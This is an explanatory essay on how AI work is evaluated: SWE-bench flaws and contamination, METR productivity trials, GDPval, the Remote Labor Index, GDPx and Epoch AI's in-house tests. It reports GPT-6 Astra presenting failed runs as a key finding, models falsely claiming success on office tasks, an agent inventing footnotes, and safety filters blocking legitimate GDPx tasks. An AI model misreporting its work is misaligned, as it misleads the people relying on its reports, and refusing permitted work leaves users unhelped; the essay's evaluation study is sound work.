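METR showed that tests can be too lenient, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) showed that they can also be too strict. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from an older set. It has since stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

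OpenAI staff examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which make up 16% of the whole benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated an error rate of 5% to 10% the year before.

The most common flaw was a test that required the fix to be written one way. In a task from the project pylint, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a function by another name fails. Other tests check for work that nobody requested. One task from the mathematics project SymPy describes a single fault, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

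OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't specify. The model's reasoning shows that it knew the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, and each could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix when given only the task's ID.

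Contamination and unfair tests make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can also reproduce the names the tests expect. A model that solved every sound task and none of the 82 flawed ones would score about 84%. The best model in the study by Goel and colleagues scored 89.4%, so it probably passed some of the flawed tasks too, through memorization or a good guess.

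Strict tests also affect METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed. Its side check supports this assumption, since the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of 27 issues. But METR did not choose those issues at random, and OpenAI's audit suggests that tests reject valid patches more often on hard tasks. If maintainers would have accepted a tenth of the failed patches, the corrected gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18, which is still substantial.

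OpenAI had a commercial reason to criticise the benchmark, which Anthropic's models had led for most of its history, but OpenAI's examples are public and anyone can check them. OpenAI later also criticised SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended, on which the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be. They found some tests that were too strict and others that checked too little, so that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

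Both benchmarks take their tasks from old pull requests, which OpenAI thinks is the underlying cause of the problem. Developers wrote the tests in those pull requests to check one specific change, often after long discussions that aren't shown to the model. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. FrontierCode does this, and also uses a language model to adjust its tests when a valid patch uses different names.

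### Does AI make developers faster?

Even a perfect verdict on a patch would not show whether AI saves its users any time. METR had tested this directly a year before the maintainer study. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided for each one whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The measure was the change in average completion time:

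change = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so a slowdown was likely but its size was uncertain. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that the maintainer study makes the slowdown a little less surprising. A patch that passes its tests may still need substantial work before a demanding project will accept it. However, the developers in the trial knew their code very well, and Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other developers or later models.

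METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include no change.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. These are the tasks where AI saves the most time. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. People who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

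A reanalysis of the data fits this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If participants withheld many such tasks, the average would understate the benefit.

Surveys don't require taking AI away from anyone, but they rely on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the first trial. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had helped them. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. The answers differ partly because people use AI for tasks they otherwise wouldn't have bothered with, such as making an interactive display of their data. METR's staff reported the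 smallest gains in value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Code review is another reason why faster coding may not bring an equal increase in finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used company records from 718 firms and found that coding agents raised productivity, but that code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. Review is also the stage at which METR's maintainers rejected code that had passed its tests.

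For METR's latest estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Because the estimate relies largely on tasks with clear answers, it may not hold for work that a person has to judge.

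## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: finished work judged by professionals

Most professions have no equivalent of the automatic tests programmers use, so someone who knows the work has to judge a sales forecast or a floor plan. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 used this kind of judging on a large scale, and their first results seem to contradict each other. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model equalled or beat a professional in nearly half of the comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best AI agent did acceptable work on one project in 40.

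### GDPval: which piece of work is better?

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because economic statistics guided its choice of tasks. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its work was digital, based on GPT-4o's classification of its tasks in a US government database. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

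Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, the expert's own finished version, and often reference files. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote as an Excel file, using a price list and international health standards available online. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports and images into a report on an insurance claim.

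To grade the 220 public tasks, a different expert from the same occupation reviews the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranks the work. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts judged each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes named itself.

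The main result is the win-or-tie rate:

win-or-tie rate = (wins + ties) / all comparisons

Two equally good professionals would each score more than 50% on this measure, because ties count for both. If 14% of their comparisons ended in ties and they split the rest evenly, each would have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. The first top score, 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, was therefore a little further below equality than a comparison with 50% suggests.

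Claude did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting, and black squares appeared in over half of its PDF files. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt instructing GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

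### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

The RLI uses jobs that freelancers had already done. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, recruited 358 freelancers through the hiring platform Upwork and bought samples of their past work. They added some projects from other sources and ended up with 240, worth $143,991 in total. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the finished human work. One project is a set of five short 3D animations that show off a pair of earbuds, and another is a web game in which players merge falling objects.

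Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the commissioned job. The AI's work may have small flaws if the freelancer's has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every point and still look unprofessional.

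The agent Manus had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%, or six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each automated five. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 in total, or about $290 each, less than half the average for the whole set.

Evaluators recorded why the work fell short. The categories overlap, because one delivery can have several faults.

| Problem | Share of AI deliveries | Example |
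|---|---|---|
| Below professional standard | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete or malformed | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistent | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

Scale AI describes a jewellery project with several of these faults. The client wanted the diamond in an existing ring replaced with one of a different cut. The agent ignored the supplied picture and delivered two AI-generated images of new rings, which didn't match each other. Agents succeeded on other projects, including sound effects for a retro video game, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

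Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of careful judging because almost all the AI work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would still agree about 94% of the time. In a better check, two of the researchers re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no acceptable AI work that evaluators had rejected. The full set could still contain a few such mistakes, but even an error rate of 5.8%, the highest the check leaves plausible, would raise the top score only to about 8%.

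### Why the first scores were so far apart

The most obvious difference between the two benchmarks is task length. GDPval tasks took professionals about 7 hours on average, and RLI projects took about 29. A few very long jobs raise both averages. The medians are closer, at 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks and 11.5 for the RLI. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of up to two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

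But the RLI shows no such decline. When the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped projects by how long they had taken people, newer models did about as well on long projects as on short ones, or slightly better. This suggests that length doesn't explain the low scores. Models still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

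The kind of output probably matters more. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office documents (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Many RLI projects involve video, 3D models, architectural drawings or product design. An agent can reread a report it has written, but to check an animation it has to watch the movement and listen to the sound. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents being unable to check such work or fix its mistakes. The few successes also fit this explanation, because many involved text, code, or a single image or sound.

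The selection of projects widened the gap. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those jobs, so they would have provided little information. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to track progress, but it means the 2.5% doesn't estimate the share of all remote work that AI could do. Other exclusions may have had the opposite effect. For example, the RLI has no tutoring, customer service or project management because its projects can't involve talking to a client or working in a team.

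Task specification explains less of the disagreement, since both benchmarks supply everything the worker needs. Experts considered 89% of GDPval's requests well specified. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. RLI briefs are also complete, and the standard prompt includes an instruction not to ask questions. Both scores may therefore be higher than they would be in an office where nobody has written down exactly what to do.

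An expert comparing two reports can prefer the human one even if the model's is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to look again at work by GPT-5 that had lost. They rated it "bad" or "catastrophic" about 29% of the time and "acceptable but subpar" about 48% of the time. The other 23% of the time, they thought the model's version was better. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unusable, more than 80% of all its work was usable.

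Judging whether work is acceptable should therefore have produced higher RLI scores than making it compete with a professional's work would have. Two features of the judging may have partly offset this. RLI evaluators know which work is the human reference, and their training describes common faults in AI work. They also reject a delivery as soon as they find one flaw that makes it unusable, so a good video with a missing source file can fail. Neither feature is likely to explain most of the failures, because many of the faults were obvious. Evaluators reached a verdict in only 11 minutes on average.

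The RLI's first test setup also held models back. Brand and Burnham point out that agents had one hour to do work that had taken people days, and lacked much of the relevant software. The organisers extended the time limit and installed more software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, but it still scored only about 4%.

### Scores in 2026

Brand and Burnham report that, as of February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top GDPval score from expert graders, 74%. It won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%. GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, scored a similar 71% but won only 50%. OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra in September, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

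Winning comparisons saves time only if checking the model's work is quick. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and H is the time the expert needs without AI. For GPT-5, M was about 4 minutes, R was 109 minutes, H was 404 minutes and w was 0.39. The expected time is about 360 minutes, a saving of only 11%, even though the model alone was 90 times as fast as the expert. If w were 0.74 and the other figures stayed the same, the expected time would fall to about 218 minutes. The formula doesn't include the consequences of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

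Claude Fable 5 had the top score on the leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* in July 2026, at 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Fable 5's score was first listed as 16.1%. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If the model had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

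With 240 projects, a score of 15.8% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Fable 5's lead over the older models is too large to be luck, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is five projects and could be luck.

Some of the improvement since 2025 comes from better elicitation. Agents now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A separate critic agent inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project because its tokens cost more, while the other two models had $50. The Center for AI Safety has not published a score for an older model in this setup, so it's unknown how much of the rise from the previous record of 4.2% is due to the models themselves.

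An acceptance rate also doesn't measure progress below the standard. Fable 5's version of the engagement ring is much better than earlier attempts, but the Center for AI Safety still considers it unprofessional because the prongs are crudely designed, so it counts as a failure, just as a corrupt file would. To measure such progress, evaluators also compare pairs of AI deliveries and convert the results into ratings. In 2025, newer models generally had higher ratings than older ones, although every automation rate was below 3%.

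### Replacing the experts with a model

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues measured how well it matched the experts:

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

GDPval's experts and its automated grader score each comparison 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work is better. The grader's average agreement with an expert was 66%, compared with 71% between two experts. Choosing a winner by coin toss would give 50%.

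Those averages include some easy cases. GPT-4o's win rate was only 12.5%, so a grader that always chose the human's work would have agreed with most of the verdicts on it. Agreement was lower for strong OpenAI models, possibly because the grader favoured work like its own, a common bias in LLM judges. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts.

The best-known automated version is GDPval-AA, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It runs every model in the same setup on the 220 public tasks, has a judge compare the models' work in pairs, and calculates Elo ratings. The original version used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and left out the professionals' work, so it could rank models but couldn't give a win-or-tie rate against people. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the second version used human work to anchor the scale. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking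 Methodology* describes version 2.1 as using a panel of judges and anchoring the scale to the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose rating is fixed at 1,600.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads an undated Artificial Analysis leaderboard for that version with 1,866 points. On the usual Elo scale, its work would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's, but that doesn't show how often it would beat a professional's.

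OpenAI's 66% applies to its own grader, not to the judges of GDPval-AA. The two approaches have also been hard to compare because they covered different models. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored well above GPT-5.2 on GDPval-AA, and GPT-5.2 had scored 71% when graded by experts. Brand and Burnham thought Opus might therefore beat the 74% record if experts graded it, but OpenAI had not published such a test.

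The RLI allows a more direct comparison, because the Center for AI Safety had both people and an AI judge assess the same models. The Center first adjusted the judge's threshold so that its acceptance rate for four older systems matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

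One bathroom design shows how an AI judge can go wrong. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the room made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but that requires using design software, which is also a weakness of the agents doing the work. Automated grading is reasonable for ranking models on such projects, but a company deciding whether to rely on a model needs a person to inspect its work.

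### Should the economy decide what to test?

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI, objects to choosing fields by their share of GDP. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the best models are worth their price. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 of these, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, law and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. They also consider GDPval outdated because it was designed before agents were widely used.

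GDPx has 206 tasks, which SemiAnalysis made with 14 specialised data suppliers. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led on 26 November 2026 with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Safety filters lower both scores by blocking some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment, so the paper includes a second ranking without those fields. The main ranking is more useful to a customer who needs help with biology, since a blocked answer is no use to them, but the second is a better measure of what the models can do.

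GDPx leaves more room for improvement than GDPval does, but some of its tasks may be too hard to be informative. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in law and finance, so those tasks could not show which models were better. The second ranking therefore gives partial credit in those fields.

The choice of fields also helps keep GDPx scores low. Government was one of the sectors where the strongest models came closest to matching professionals on GDPval, and GDPx leaves it out, much as the RLI leaves out content writing. This selection is useful to a reader who wants to know whether the newest model is worth its price for chip design, but less useful to a housing department or an estate agency, whose work may need only a cheaper model. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the fields it calls most valuable, since it sells analysis of the AI industry and published both GDPx articles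 for paying subscribers. Its revenue forecast may be right, but GDPx scores can't be used to test it, because SemiAnalysis chose the benchmark's fields based on that forecast.

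## Epoch AI's attempt to hand its own work to models

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and GDPx cover many occupations and employers. Epoch AI has tested more narrowly whether models can do its own staff's work well enough to use. One researcher made a first attempt in February 2026, and a larger test followed in October.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho compares relying on tasks that are easy to mark to searching only under a streetlight. His main example is GDPval, on which GPT-5.2 matched professionals while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. He proposes giving up some rigour by picking tasks that people regularly do at work, letting a model try them, and repeating the exercise as models improve.

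GDPval's weakness is more likely to be that its tasks come with complete instructions than that it needs quick marking, since its expert grading is slow. Companies may also be slow to adopt models that could already help them, which would keep the economic effect small even if the benchmark were perfect.

Ho chose three tasks he expected to be hard for AI, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and asked whether he would use the result.

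The first task was to rebuild the interactive web page for GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation, which has over forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had access to the paper and the original page. It produced a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real GATE model's, and the site lacked a feature for comparing settings.

The second task was to write an article Ho had already published, on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 received the survey data and some earlier articles as examples of style. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some survey questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims the data didn't support. Ho gave about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues do for him. The model added graphs and links but introduced new problems, and Ho decided it would be easier to start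 again than to repair the draft.

The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes Ho about two hours of mostly tedious work. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy the whole text and resorted to reading it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers.

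Ho then forecast when AI would do each task well enough for him to use the result.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page | 10% | late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | mid-2028 |

Ho based the first forecast on METR's time horizons. He expected models to complete day-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by the end of 2026, and he guessed that the web page would take a person several days. For publishing, he cites METR's finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by sight. He found no such trend for writing, so that forecast is closer to a hunch. He finds writing articles easier than building web interfaces, but he expects AI to master writing later, partly because laboratories earn more from coding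 and can measure it more easily.

If the three outcomes were independent, Ho's forecasts would imply a 77% chance that AI succeeds at none of the tasks by the end of 2026 (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90). A year without a success would therefore be only weak evidence of how good the forecasts are.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI can do all three tasks. He gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast, for which staff prepare questions in advance. If a model wrote better questions, staff would still need to understand the answers and ask good follow-ups during the recording, and how well they did that would then limit the episode's quality.

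### Eleven tasks and a rubric

The larger test is called the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart list its five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models attempted 11 tasks. Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help, so it couldn't benefit from comments as Claude had in Ho's trial.

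The models' work was marked against rubrics based on the standards Epoch AI sets for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the average share of rubric items that each model's work met. A score of 100% on a task would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand that task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, at 65%.

Their summary gives no figure for how often two markers agreed. Agreement probably varies a good deal between items, since two people will nearly always agree on whether a report contains a chart but may well disagree on whether the chart is clear.

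The best closed models, available only through their makers' services, did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or use judgement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with clearly defined work. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) provides some outside support. Hughes and Alexander wrote rubrics for 40 complete projects and used an automated grader, and most recent models did well on the structured tasks.

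### A crowded chart and a false finding

In one design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and had to make a new one in the same style. It crammed in so much information that the chart did not communicate its point. An Epoch AI designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

A designer who studies good examples can notice what they leave out as well as which fonts and colours they use. The model had the examples but apparently didn't learn from them what to leave out. Its crowded chart could have earned full marks under a rubric that listed only the required information, so someone had to include clarity in the standard and then look at the chart.

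The other failure is harder to see. GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial that researchers run before a full study. It set each model's token limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Suppose the pilot had 100 runs, of which 22 returned nothing and 60 returned a correct answer. Counting the empty runs as wrong gives a score of 60%. Leaving them out gives 60 out of 78, or 77%, but that may be too generous, because the runs that finished in time may have had easier questions. A careful researcher would check why the 22 runs were empty, raise the time limit and rerun them. If they then returned answers, the original time limit was probably why they had been empty.

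Human testers make the same kind of mistake, such as the one-hour limit in the first version of the Remote Labor Index. Astra's error was worse because Astra drew a conclusion from the empty runs.

The false finding could also do an employer more harm than the crowded chart, because it is harder to notice. Anyone can see in a few seconds that a chart is crowded, but a manager who reads only the write-up of the experiment might believe the false finding. Catching it would mean checking the records of the individual runs. Models often report success after failing, at least on office software. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an analysis in which such false confidence accounted for 72% of failures by Claude Opus, 84% by GPT-5.4 and 91% by Gemini. Zapier sells automation software and made the benchmark, but the pattern resembles what happened in the pilot.

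### Why 65% of a rubric is not 65% of the way

Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met mostly the easier items. In research design, for instance, models can suggest promising directions but have trouble turning them into runnable experiments. If so, moving from 65% to 100% could take much longer than reaching 65% did.

The items may also differ in importance. An experiment could score highly for running the code, saving the data and writing a clear report, and lose only one point for a wrong conclusion that makes the work useless. Hong and colleagues overlook this when they describe the models as reaching 65% of the quality required of an employee, since that treats every item as equally valuable.

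An employer usually needs all the essential items at once. If a model meets each item with probability p, and success on one item is independent of success on the others, the chance that it meets all n items is:

pⁿ

With 20 essential items and p = 0.65, the chance of meeting all of them is about 1 in 5,500. It rises to 12% when p is 0.90, 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the same pieces of work, so complete successes are more common than this. Still, the calculation shows how a rubric score can climb for a long time with little change in the number of usable results, which can then rise quickly.

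Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each of these pieces if an employee had submitted it. Under GDPval's formula for expected time, work that is never good enough only adds reviewing time, because the expert still does the whole task by hand. A flawed draft saves time only if repairing it is quicker than starting again, and repairing Ho's article wasn't quicker.

AutomationBench uses both kinds of score. Its headline figure counts a task as a success only if the result passes every check. Zapier also records the share of checks passed, but only to help developers find faults and train models. This division is sensible because buyers need to know how often the work is usable, and developers also need to know whether a failed attempt was close.

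Another way to describe the distance to automation is by how much a person still has to do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates over sixty tasks in AI research on a scale from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction, and at 4 it does most of the task while a person supervises and approves the result. Epoch AI acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, but a move from 3 to 4 means that someone's daily work has changed, while a rise in a rubric score from 65% to 75% might not change anything.

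### The task that models now do

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this step. This is progress since February, when Claude Opus 4.5 still put text in the wrong places on Ho's graphs.

"Usually" is a reasonable standard for a simple chart, because a person can spot a bad one quickly and ask for another. The same success rate would be much less useful for pilot experiments if the failures looked like Astra's.

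Removing finished tasks also lowers the average. If all tasks count equally, a twelfth task with a perfect score would have raised Fable 5.1's result from 65% to about 68%. The difference is small, but if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average could stay near 65% while staff hand over more of their work. A running count of the tasks Epoch AI has handed over would show this progress.

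### The same models on the Epoch Capabilities Index

In October, GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Based on a newer way of calculating the index, Stewart gives a 99% probability that Astra is the more capable model, but the two tied on Epoch AI's own work.

These results don't necessarily conflict. The 99% is the level of confidence that Astra is ahead on the kinds of tests in the index, and a nearly certain lead can still be small. Epoch AI's work may also require a different mix of skills. Lee splits the index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The October tasks include building data tools, and none of the five areas is mathematics, so Astra's strength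 in mathematics may have helped it little.

Chance could also have produced the tie. If the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap over 11 tasks would be 20/√11, or about six points. A tie would then be compatible with a real lead of up to about 12 points for either model.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record on the index to 174. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested it, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch AI's tasks. None of the six met the standard for employees, including the two that led the index. That result helps a manager decide whether to hand over a task, but "not good enough" in both months can't show whether the newer models came closer. The rubric scores are a better measure of that, despite their faults.

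### One employer, marking its own work

The eleven tasks cover five areas, or about two tasks per area, and each model attempted each task only once, so a single unlucky run can noticeably change a model's result. The finding that models are relatively weak at open-ended work is more believable than any exact score because it also appears in Ho's trial.

Epoch AI also has particular needs, because its designers have a house style and its researchers study AI models, which few other employers do. A company with looser standards might accept the crowded chart, and a bank might reject data tools that satisfy Epoch AI. Hong and Burnham limit their conclusion, writing that current models can't yet replace workers, "at least not at Epoch". Ho, writing for Epoch AI, invites economists, lawyers and mathematicians to try three of their own regular tasks. Many such trials would cover more kinds of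 work, but each tester would set a different standard.

Staff who mark work from their own office know what the task is for, so they can recognise a result that looks good but is useless. But they may also know who made it, and a marker familiar with a colleague's published chart could take points off a model's version just for being different. Staff also have a personal interest in the outcome, since they are judging whether a machine can do their jobs. That could make them harsher on the models, though an organisation that studies AI might equally want to report that the models succeeded.

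A comparison with human work would help with both problems. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the patches that human developers wrote, so a perfect score may be more than employees achieve on a first attempt. Ho's articles go through rounds of comments before publication. Epoch AI could give the same 11 tasks to new employees, allow them one attempt without help, and mix their unlabelled work with the models'. If the employees met 85% of the rubric items, the best models would trail them by 20 points, compared with 35 points for a perfect score.

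Even that comparison would leave out much of what an employee does. A new employee who didn't know what token limit to set could ask a colleague, and the rules of the October test didn't allow the models to do so. The test is therefore a better guide to whether Epoch AI can leave a model alone with a task than to how much the model could help someone who works alongside it. Judgement in research looks weak elsewhere too: when Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, the best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a human one, according to Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

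## An app release and research projects: single long tasks studied closely

Epoch AI gave each model one attempt, without help, at each of its 11 tasks. In May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues proposed open-world evaluations, which concentrate on one or a few long tasks. People may help when the agent gets stuck on something irrelevant to the evaluation, and researchers then read the log of everything it did. The group also introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that runs such evaluations regularly. Its first task for an agent was to release an iPhone app.

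### Five differences from a benchmark

Kapoor and colleagues describe open-world evaluations along five dimensions. The table contrasts them with ordinary benchmarks.

| Dimension | Ordinary benchmark | Open-world evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | A sealed-off test environment | Real users, services or platforms |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Days or weeks, in many steps that depend on one another |
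| Number of tasks | A large set | One or a few |
| Human intervention | Only to set up the test | Allowed when an obstacle has nothing to do with the ability under test |
| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the log |

An evaluation doesn't have to fit the right-hand column on every row. Anthropic livestreamed Claude playing a Pokémon game in a sealed-off environment, but the game was a single task lasting weeks, and people studied how Claude played. GDPval closely resembles an open-world evaluation when experts spend an hour on each comparison, and an ordinary benchmark when a language model does the grading. Using an agent in the real world counts as an evaluation only if someone systematically documents what the agent did. Anthropic's agents found security flaws in the Firefox browser, for example, but the aim was to fix Firefox.

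### Why look for a model's best result?

Estimating how often a model succeeds at a task takes many attempts, but a single success shows that the task is possible. Kapoor and colleagues care most about what is possible, because an ability that now requires a large budget and a patient helper may soon be cheap and common. Early evidence of such an ability gives app stores, hospitals or legislators time to prepare.

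Benchmarks are badly suited to finding such abilities. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude write a compiler, so a benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost about $2 million for every model tested. Someone can also easily stand by to solve CAPTCHAs for one task, but not for hundreds.

A best result, however, is weak evidence of reliability. Even a model that usually fails may succeed given enough tries, but it will probably fail for someone who runs it only once. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the success rate over many attempts, or per dollar spent, where affordable.

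### An app for breathing exercises

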